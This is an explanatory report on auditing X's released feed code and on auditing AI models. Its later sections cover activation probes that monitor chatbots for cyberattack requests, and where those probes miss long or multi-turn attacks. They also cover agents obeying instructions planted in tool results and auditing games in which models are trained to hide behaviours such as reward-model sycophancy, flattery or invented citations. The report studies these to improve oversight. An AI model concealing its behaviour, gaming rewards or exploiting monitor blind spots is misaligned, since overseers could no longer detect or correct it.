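For the 2025 version, X rebuilt its default timeline, For You, around a single top-level pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the release. By Bekavac and Mayer's count, these old files refer to 36 parameters that the release does not define. The July 2023 version defines all of them, with names and default values.

An auditor who only searched the code would take each of these references for a dead-end, because a component needs a value that is missing. Without the reachability check, she would have accused X of hiding 36 more settings of its current feed. One of these parameters exempts verified authors from a rule that a post from outside the viewer's network needs a like or follow from someone inside it. Others belong to filters against "competitor" accounts and links, and 17 are the engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. The auditor might have reported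 that X currently exempts verified accounts from this rule and filters out links to its rivals, with secret settings in both cases. X may do either of these things in code it has not published, but these files are no evidence that it does, because nothing in the 2025 feed leads to them.

Bekavac and Mayer write that their own traversal would have produced such findings if they had skipped the check. They recommend that companies publish a list of the pipelines each product runs, so auditors don't have to reconstruct the connections.

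### From classifiers to Grok's labels

The published code also includes training code, left over from 2023, for a classifier that detects abusive posts. No released pipeline now calls this classifier. The code shows that it uses a multilingual version of the language model BERT and can assign eight labels. X withheld the weights, the training data and the names of some inputs. With these, a researcher could have studied where the classifier drew the line between abusive and acceptable posts.

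In the 2025 version, Grok does part of this work. If a switch is on, the system attaches 13 Grok annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or of low quality, and a "slop" score. The filters that act on these labels are easy to read, but the release doesn't define "spam" or "slop", and a label's name is weak evidence of its criteria. Bekavac and Mayer give an example of this from Meta's personal AI agent, Muse. According to files that a third party copied from the agent's virtual machine and posted online, the agent is told that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist", which includes the sites of the *New York Times* and the BBC.

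One annotation records whether a post leans left, leans right or is neutral. In a comment next to it, a programmer wrote that it is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score factor or model input that uses it. However, the system can log a user's ID with the number of posts of each kind it showed that user. This logging is off by default, and the code does not show whether X has turned it on or who receives the logs.

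If X published Grok's prompts and weights, the labels would move from interface-only to parameter-dependent in Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, but an auditor might still be unable to reproduce them. A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose Grok would label a borderline post as spam in 60% of runs. The system runs Grok once on the post, stores the label and reuses it whenever the post is a candidate for someone's feed. If the stored label is "spam" and the auditor's own run gives "not spam", she cannot conclude that X altered the label or that the filter malfunctioned.

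Bekavac and Mayer call such outputs irreproducible by construction, which is a little too strong. Operators can set a language model to choose the most probable word every time, and an outsider running identical software would then usually get the same label. But she would need those settings and the exact version of Grok that labelled the post. X could more simply provide a sample of stored labels, which Bekavac and Mayer also request. An auditor could then retrace what the filters did, and run Grok repeatedly to see how often the label could have been different.

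### Experiments on what users see

The code shows which mechanisms exist, but researchers usually study the feed from outside to find out what people see. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts that logged in twice a day during November 2022. In each session, a program saved the first 50 posts from the algorithmic feed and the first 50 from the chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts. Both lists came from the same account at about the same time, so a difference between them is hard to attribute to which accounts it follows.

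Measurements from outside can also mislead. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used feed data from February 2023 and counted 7,400 followed accounts in the chronological feed. It also counted 4,800 accounts that participants did not follow, although this feed is supposed to contain only followed accounts. These appeared because the logs list a repost under its original author. Someone unaware of this could have mistaken ordinary reposts for interference by the algorithm.

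Neither kind of data shows whether a feed changes what people think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in several respects. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. There was no significant effect on which party people supported or on their hostility to the other side.

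Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the posts in their feeds, and these data showed that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning the algorithm off made so little difference. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default.

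Reading the code could hardly have revealed this lasting effect, because the effect depends on whom users decide to follow. The experiment cannot show which component was responsible. The additional conservative posts could have come from the choice of candidates, from the weights, or from a model that had learned from users' past responses. The multipliers for paying accounts in the March 2023 code may also have contributed if those accounts leaned conservative, but neither the code nor the experiment shows whether they did. The multipliers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bekavac and Mayer cite a study by Twitter, published before Musk bought the company, in which the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

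Experiments can establish that the feed as a whole has an effect, and auditors can use the code to decide where to look for the cause. To connect the two, an auditor would have to change one component and observe the result, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioning system, or at least see which settings were active at the time. Here, the experiment also took place two years before X released the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited.

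### Requests under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act may give researchers access to some of this evidence. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. They must also assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Article 40(4) grants vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study such risks. It neither mentions source code nor excludes it. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommender system works.

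Bekavac and Mayer propose using the list of dead ends to make precise requests. Researchers would ask for the values of the weights in use and, for Grok's labels, the prompts, the definitions, the error rate of each label and a sample of stored annotations. They also suggest a small experiment on the paid checkmark, in which X would run its ranking model on matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off and report the scores. If a reply scored 0.40 without the checkmark and 0.60 with it, the status would have raised its score by half. This experiment would not require anyone to interpret the weights of a large network, but the scores alone would not establish the checkmark's effect on audience size.

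X may refuse. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. A company can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If it published the exact thresholds of its spam filters, spammers could write posts that stay just below them. Outsiders cannot tell from the release which omissions have such a justification.

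### A dated release and a newer one

Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received two substantive updates in the following two and a half years, so their findings could have been out of date for the live feed soon after any release. They present their findings as statements about the released code and cannot say which parts were active, which values X had changed or how often any filter removed a post. Their reachability check relies on the pipelines listed in the release, and X may run others.

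Outsiders also can't easily assemble the program and run it. The repository, which X named *the algorithm*, lacks the top-level build files needed to put all the components together, according to its introduction. Readers can't prove from the published code alone that X runs it. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by Sol Messing, describes the first release, in 2023, as highly redacted and incomplete but reports nothing to suggest that the code wasn't authentic.

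On 20 January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already begun their audit and X's help pages still referred to the old repository. The system described in *x algorithm*, by Musk's AI company xAI, is much simpler than the one they audited. One component collects posts from followed accounts and another finds posts from the rest of X. Phoenix, a network derived from xAI's Grok, then predicts how the user will respond to each post. The developers write that they have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and rely on this network instead.

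This makes the system easier to describe but gives an auditor fewer named signals to trace. In the 2025 version, she could see that paid status was an input to the ranking model. The new network relies mainly on a user's history of likes, replies and other responses, and whatever it has learned about kinds of authors or posts is in its weights. The January release could not reveal much about those weights, since xAI's *Phoenix* (2026) describes its contents as example code with a sample network. Researchers told Engadget that the release did not offer the transparency they would need to understand how X works.

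Some hand-tuning remained. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale compared the January code with a May update and found that the final score was still a weighted sum, with engineers setting the weights for 22 kinds of action.

A much larger update followed on 13 August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times and now includes the parameters that weight different signals. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that these are working values and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Weights this unequal can decide which of two posts ranks first, as with the bicycle photograph and its rival. An auditor who had only the 30 zeros from 2025 could not have predicted the order.

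If X really uses these values, it has filled one of the most important gaps, but for a different program from the one audited. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* lists the new program's main languages as Rust and Python, whereas the audited code was mostly Scala and Java. The 13 dead-ends therefore can't be marked as resolved one by one, and the new repository needs its own backwards walk.

Other gaps have only partly closed. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scorer before the August update. This is evidence that the published code works, but it reveals little about the live model's predictions, because a copy trained on different data has different weights. According to *What's missing*, an unsigned online list, X has withheld Phoenix's live weights, and several cut-offs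 in the code have been replaced with 9.99. These details need confirmation from an identifiable source. Business Standard reports that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers cannot learn to avoid them.

X is also testing a tool that lets some users see which labels it has applied to their account and posts over the past month. Auditors of the 2025 version could read the filters but had no record of what the filters had acted on. A user with the tool can look up her post's labels and find in the code how each one affects the post's visibility, but she still won't learn why Grok or another system assigned the label.

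It is still unclear whether the published program is the one X runs. Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, as TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The reviewers would need access to X's servers as well as its code, and X would have to repeat the check after updates.

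## Small classifiers that read a large model

X has published its scoring weights, but the predictions they multiply come from Phoenix, a large network whose parameters mean nothing to a human reader. Chatbot developers have the same problem with much larger networks. Many add a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the network's activations, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. A probe is tiny compared with the network, so an auditor might hope to inspect it even if she can't inspect the network.

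### How a linear probe works

The simplest design is a linear probe, which engineers build in four steps:

1. They run a large set of example requests through the chatbot's network and save the activations at one layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) these form a list of numbers, h. In Gemma-2-9B the list has 3,584 entries.
2. They label each request 1 if it asks for help with an attack and 0 if it doesn't.
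3. A computer searches for the weights w and the constant b that bring p = sigmoid(w·h + b) as close as possible to the labels.
4. They choose a threshold, using requests that played no part in step 3. The system then flags any request whose p is above the threshold.

The computer calculates w·h by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose h has three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b is −0.5. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73. The system flags the request if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. A real request has many tokens, so the simplest probes average the totals over all of them. The network computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

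A probe is easy to test, but it is hard to tell why it fired. It has one task and one output, so anyone with access to it and a set of labelled requests can count its misses and false alarms. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B also has only 3,585 fitted numbers, compared with about nine billion in the model, so an auditor can check its arithmetic exactly. She might find that the 1,207th activation added 0.4 to the total, but she would not know what that activation stands for, because it comes from the large network. The weights in the apartment experiments were readable because each one multiplied a familiar quantity, such as the number of bathrooms.

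### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Researchers first used probes to study what networks learn about language. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs by reading a network's activations, this may show that the network represents the difference. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the standing objection that the probe may instead have learned the distinction from its own training examples. Activations retain a great deal of information about the input text, so a flexible enough probe could learn almost any property of it.

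Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 12 and "run" tag 31. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

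selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the small network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognise from it.

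Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the method from single words to whole sentences. This limits its use for safety probes, which usually judge whole requests.

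Researchers can sometimes design a control for the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish successful from failed cases from activations in a chain of thought. Success rates vary by position in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among cases at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

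*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. Even then, the network may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where a property was useless for the task, and probes could still read it from the activations. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Correcting a probe's score has no effect on what the chatbot writes because the network doesn't use that score, whereas a concept bottleneck model is designed so that its answer depends on the concept scores.

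Whether the network itself relies on the information a probe reads matters less for a monitor, since an alarm that catches attacks is useful either way. But the operator needs the probe to keep working on new kinds of input. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious requests scored 99.6% on requests from the same dataset as its training examples, but only 29.5% and 34.2% on two other datasets of harmful requests. The paper questions whether such probes detect harm or patterns in the wording of one dataset.

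### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem in a commercial product. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts requesting help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because a security engineer's questions closely resemble an attacker's.

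The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on several other kinds of input. These included very long prompts in which the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
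|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages over tokens. In a made-up example, each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. If the prompt also contains 20 harmless tokens, the average is about 8.2, which is clearly high enough to raise an alarm. If it contains 900,000, the average is about −1, the same as for harmless code. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the weights have to add up to 1, so a huge number of harmless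 tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried designs that pick out the highest scores. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, takes the highest-scoring token under each, and adds up the results. It caught almost all of the long attacks, but it also flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts because it had so many tokens to choose from. A version with more scoring rules flagged 82% of them. The rolling-window probe averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so one odd token counts for less. They chose this design for their further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

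Attacks that develop over several turns remained difficult to detect, although the training data included some. One variant of the linear probe missed only 5.4% of them, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. No design was best on every kind of input, and none reliably detected requests that users had disguised.

The paper gives each classifier one overall error, 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks in this figure, so it can be low even when the probe misses a quarter of the attacks in one category. The weighting suits a company with many harmless users, but an auditor with other priorities would need the separate rates. Kramár and colleagues also write that a variant of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but their table gives that variant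 an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's. Elsewhere they call the best probes "comparable" to the language models, which fits the table better. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The researchers also combined the two kinds of classifier in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise uses a language model, Flash, to decide. With Flash deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. An auditor who has the scores and thresholds can tell which classifier made a particular decision. Google has since used the findings in probes that run on the public versions of Gemini.

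### A probe written as a logical rule

An auditor who knows that the probe made a decision still cannot tell why. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) try to solve this by replacing the probe's weights with a short logical rule about SAE features. Most SAE features have a verbal label, so a person can read the rule as a sentence.

Their program runs labelled examples through Gemma-2-9B and records which features are active at each of its 42 layers. It turns every feature into yes-or-no facts: whether it was active at the last token, at any token, or at least twice. It then selects the facts whose frequency differs most between positive and negative examples, and combines them with logic gates (AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which means "exactly one of the two"). A simple spam rule, adapted from the paper's illustration, would be

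spam = (an offer appears anywhere) AND NOT (the last token addresses a person by name).

"Get your free prize" meets both conditions, while "Thanks, John" meets neither.

Spanioli and David built the rules in three ways and tested them on 24 tasks, such as detecting spam, routing office support tickets and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The best method on average was a search through formulas with at most five gates. Its rules averaged 3.8 features and 3.5 gates, with a mean accuracy of 80.49%. Probes with access to about 16,000 features scored 81.66%, and the best probes on raw activations scored 83.84%.

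The short rules scored 1.17 points below the 16,000-feature probes, but the difference is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better). However, the rules had the advantage of drawing on all layers and tokens, while the larger probes read only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David gave the rules the same restricted access, they scored 74.02%, 7.64 points below the larger probes. The rules' logical form barely lowered accuracy, since other classifiers using the same few features scored between 80.39% and 80.61%.

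The results also differed by kind of task, which the averages don't show. The rules beat the 16,000-feature probes by 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend on which subjects a text mentions, but were 5.58 points worse on the 11 that depend on how sentences or ideas relate to each other. This could limit the rules' use as safety monitors, because judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions requires comparing what the user asked with what the agent did.

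### How far the rule depends on its labels

Anyone can work through one of these rules by hand and get the same answer as the computer. The words in the rule are less reliable, because they come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features with machine-written descriptions. Spanioli and David acknowledge that these descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong, and the experts who reviewed Gemma's feature labels found the same.

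One of their rules decides whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable, with 80% accuracy. According to the labels, one of its three features responds to financial performance and scientific findings, and another to legal terms and evidence. Neither has an obvious connection to grammar. The features may really respond to something else, such as formal writing, in which case the labels are misleading. Or the labels may be right, and the rule may rely on a coincidence in the dataset, such as more of the acceptable sentences coming from formal texts. A reader can't tell from the rule whether to relabel the features or replace the rule.

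Even a plausible label needs checking. The rule for support tickets assigns a ticket to human resources if either of two features is active, and the label of one mentions employment discrimination. The label alone is little evidence that the feature responds to discrimination rather than to employment in general. An auditor could test this by writing tickets about holiday pay and checking whether the feature becomes active. Such tests are practical with a short rule because she has only a few features to examine instead of thousands.

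Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand these rules better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. The apartment experiments are a reason for caution because participants could apply two visible weights but still failed to correct the model's worst errors.

### What the original activations add

An auditor working after the event often has only a transcript. If a monitor needs the activations from the original run, she can't rerun it from the text alone. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these activations contribute.

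In the main experiment, a language model reads a personal story from an online forum and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The user includes a hint about the answer. The monitor is applied only to cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and it predicts whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers can check this prediction because they also ran the model without the hint.

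The monitor is a small set of extra weights that the researchers attach to the same model and switch on after the conversation ends. They trained one monitor on the original conversations and three others on altered versions. The first alteration paraphrased the user's message, the second packed the whole conversation into one message, and the third kept everything but added a note that it was a replay. Each alteration changes the activations while preserving most or all of the text. For comparison, the researchers also used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, the hint probably changed its choice.

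| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased message | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Conversation in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation with a note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difference between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitors with the original activations had the highest AUROC on every model, but by no more than 0.014 over the strongest altered version. An auditor with the transcript and a copy of the model could therefore recover most of what the monitor detects. She would need the model because all four monitors work on its activations.

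The difference between the two answers did nearly as well as the trained monitors and is much easier to read. It was less reliable on borderline cases, where paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint mattered. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest, and the original activations often gave a larger advantage there. The experiments allowed only two answers and no written reasoning, so this single number may be less useful for an agent working through a long task.

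In a similar comparison, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that a probe predicting a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions clearly beat classifiers that read only text. Its advantage over a simple measure of the model's uncertainty was only 0.033 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends comparing probes with such a measure as standard practice, because the result shows whether reading activations is worth the access it requires. If the simple measure does as well, an auditor also has a reason to prefer it, since she can understand its input.

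### From scores to alarms

A monitor with a high AUROC may detect no attacks when the operator sets a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable. Suppose that 6 of 100 harmless requests score higher than every attack, and the other 94 score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.94. To limit false alarms to 5% of harmless requests, the operator has to set the threshold above at least one of those six requests, and therefore above every attack, so the monitor detects none of them.

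*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict when AI agents would carry out instructions planted in the tool results they read. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed the instructions.

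Monitors in two other tests were more useful, though less so than one might expect from their AUROCs. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with text, had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64.2% of those requests at the 5% setting. A similar monitor that predicted refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 71.9%. Both beat monitors that used only text or other visible information. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors generally fail.

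Repeated checks also add to the false alarms. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times, and each check has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, this is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. The same calculation applies to an operator who runs many monitors on one request. Spanioli and David showed that a server can run 1,000 of their rules at once and lose only 2 to 3% of its speed. If 100 monitors each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off on 63% of harmless requests.

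Engineers need enough harmless cases to set a threshold. Suppose they set it at the highest score among m harmless cases. If all m come from the lower 95% of harmless scores, the threshold is too low and the true false-alarm rate will exceed 5%. The chance of this is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. In a test of web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which could be mistaken for a perfect record on false alarms.

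Even with enough examples, the threshold may not suit new cases. In the test with planted instructions, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate, but two of the monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new harmless cases.

Attacks can also be even rarer than the chatbot's lies in the earlier example, where false alarms outnumbered true ones by eleven to one. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack and that a monitor has the same rates as that lie detector, 90% detection and 1% false alarms. These rates are close to those of Google's rolling-window probe on short prompts, which detected 91.4% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. In a million inputs:

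| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 (0.9%) are true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

A second classifier can reduce the number of false alarms. If a language model reviewed all the alarms, kept 90% of the true ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 81 true and 500 false alarms would remain. People could review 581 cases far more easily than 10,089, but the two stages together would now miss 19 of the 100 attacks. These figures assume that the language model can recognise the probe's mistakes. If both misread the same harmless requests, more false alarms will remain.

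### What an auditor can learn from the probe

Suppose a student complains that a chatbot blocked her question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. If a probe made the decision, an auditor can look up its score and threshold and repeat the calculation. The auditor can also collect similar questions and count how many the probe wrongly flags. Google's rolling-window probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security, a category that includes questions about past breaches. If that rate is too high, engineers can raise the threshold or retrain the probe without altering the chatbot. Finding and repairing such a fault is much easier in the probe than in the large model.

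The auditor still has to reword the student's question and run it again to find out what raised the score, just as she would with the large model. If the monitor is a GateWatch rule, she can name the features that were active, but she must check their labels before relying on them. If the probe lets the question through, she learns very little from its score about how the chatbot then composes its answer. Her error counts apply only to the version of the chatbot she tested, because an update can change the activations that the probe reads.

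## Auditing a whole model with more or less access

A probe checks for one property that its designers chose in advance, but an auditor who receives a new language model often doesn't know which property to look for. The model might flatter its users, favour one country's foreign policy or cheat on programming tasks, and she has to find the fault before she can build a detector for it. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so it is hard to measure how well auditors find them. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors can find it.

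### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators try to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can check their guesses. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the animals biologists study in laboratories.

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. It trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies, while a team that succeeded could also examine the weights and the training data.

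The result suggests that more access helps auditors, but only one team had to work without it, and the weights came together with the training data, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such games are also hard to repeat, because skilled investigators are scarce and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. AI agents can play as often as researchers like, since each run starts without memory of the last.

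### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare many tools on many faults. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another invents citations about AI safety.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of these models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. Combining the two teaching methods with the two concealment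 methods gave four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always write instructions for the target model and talk to it. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each of the 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

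Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target without looking inside it. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target has to continue from there. With user sampling, the target writes the next message as if it were the user. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, sends them to the target and returns the results.

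Five other tools work on activations. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles describe the activations, as in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The logit lens shows which words the network would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The last two steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations to push it towards honesty or confessing.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
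|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. They didn't help when used with one prompt at a time, so the gain came from the variety and number of prompts. They require more than a chat window, because the auditor has to control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A company could allow this without revealing any weights.

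The 58.0% figure also averages over a large difference between models. Text completion in batches succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on the models trained on conversations must be about 31%. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to continue a suitable opening with similar text, which reveals the behaviour.

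### When activations helped

Tools that use activations also depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Behaviour taught with | Training to hide it | Average effect of the five activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Discreet examples only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

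Over all 56 models, these effects nearly cancel out. Steering towards honesty did badly enough to lower the average. The other four tools average about three points better than chat alone, still far below the batch tools' gain of 16 to 22 points.

One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the active features included AI governance and criticism of governments, and the agent then asked about particular policies. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the batch tools. No activation tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling in batches succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

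The comparison is somewhat unfair to three of the activation tools. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens returned results only for 50 fixed prompts, while the agent could give the batch tools a hint about what to try next. An auditor with real white-box access could run the autoencoder on any conversation. On the other hand, the model with a bias against AI regulation was one of twelve on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so its results may be better than those for a new model.

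### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it could have run it one prompt at a time. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent noticed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in only 37 when it had Petri's summaries, which it relied on instead of exploring.

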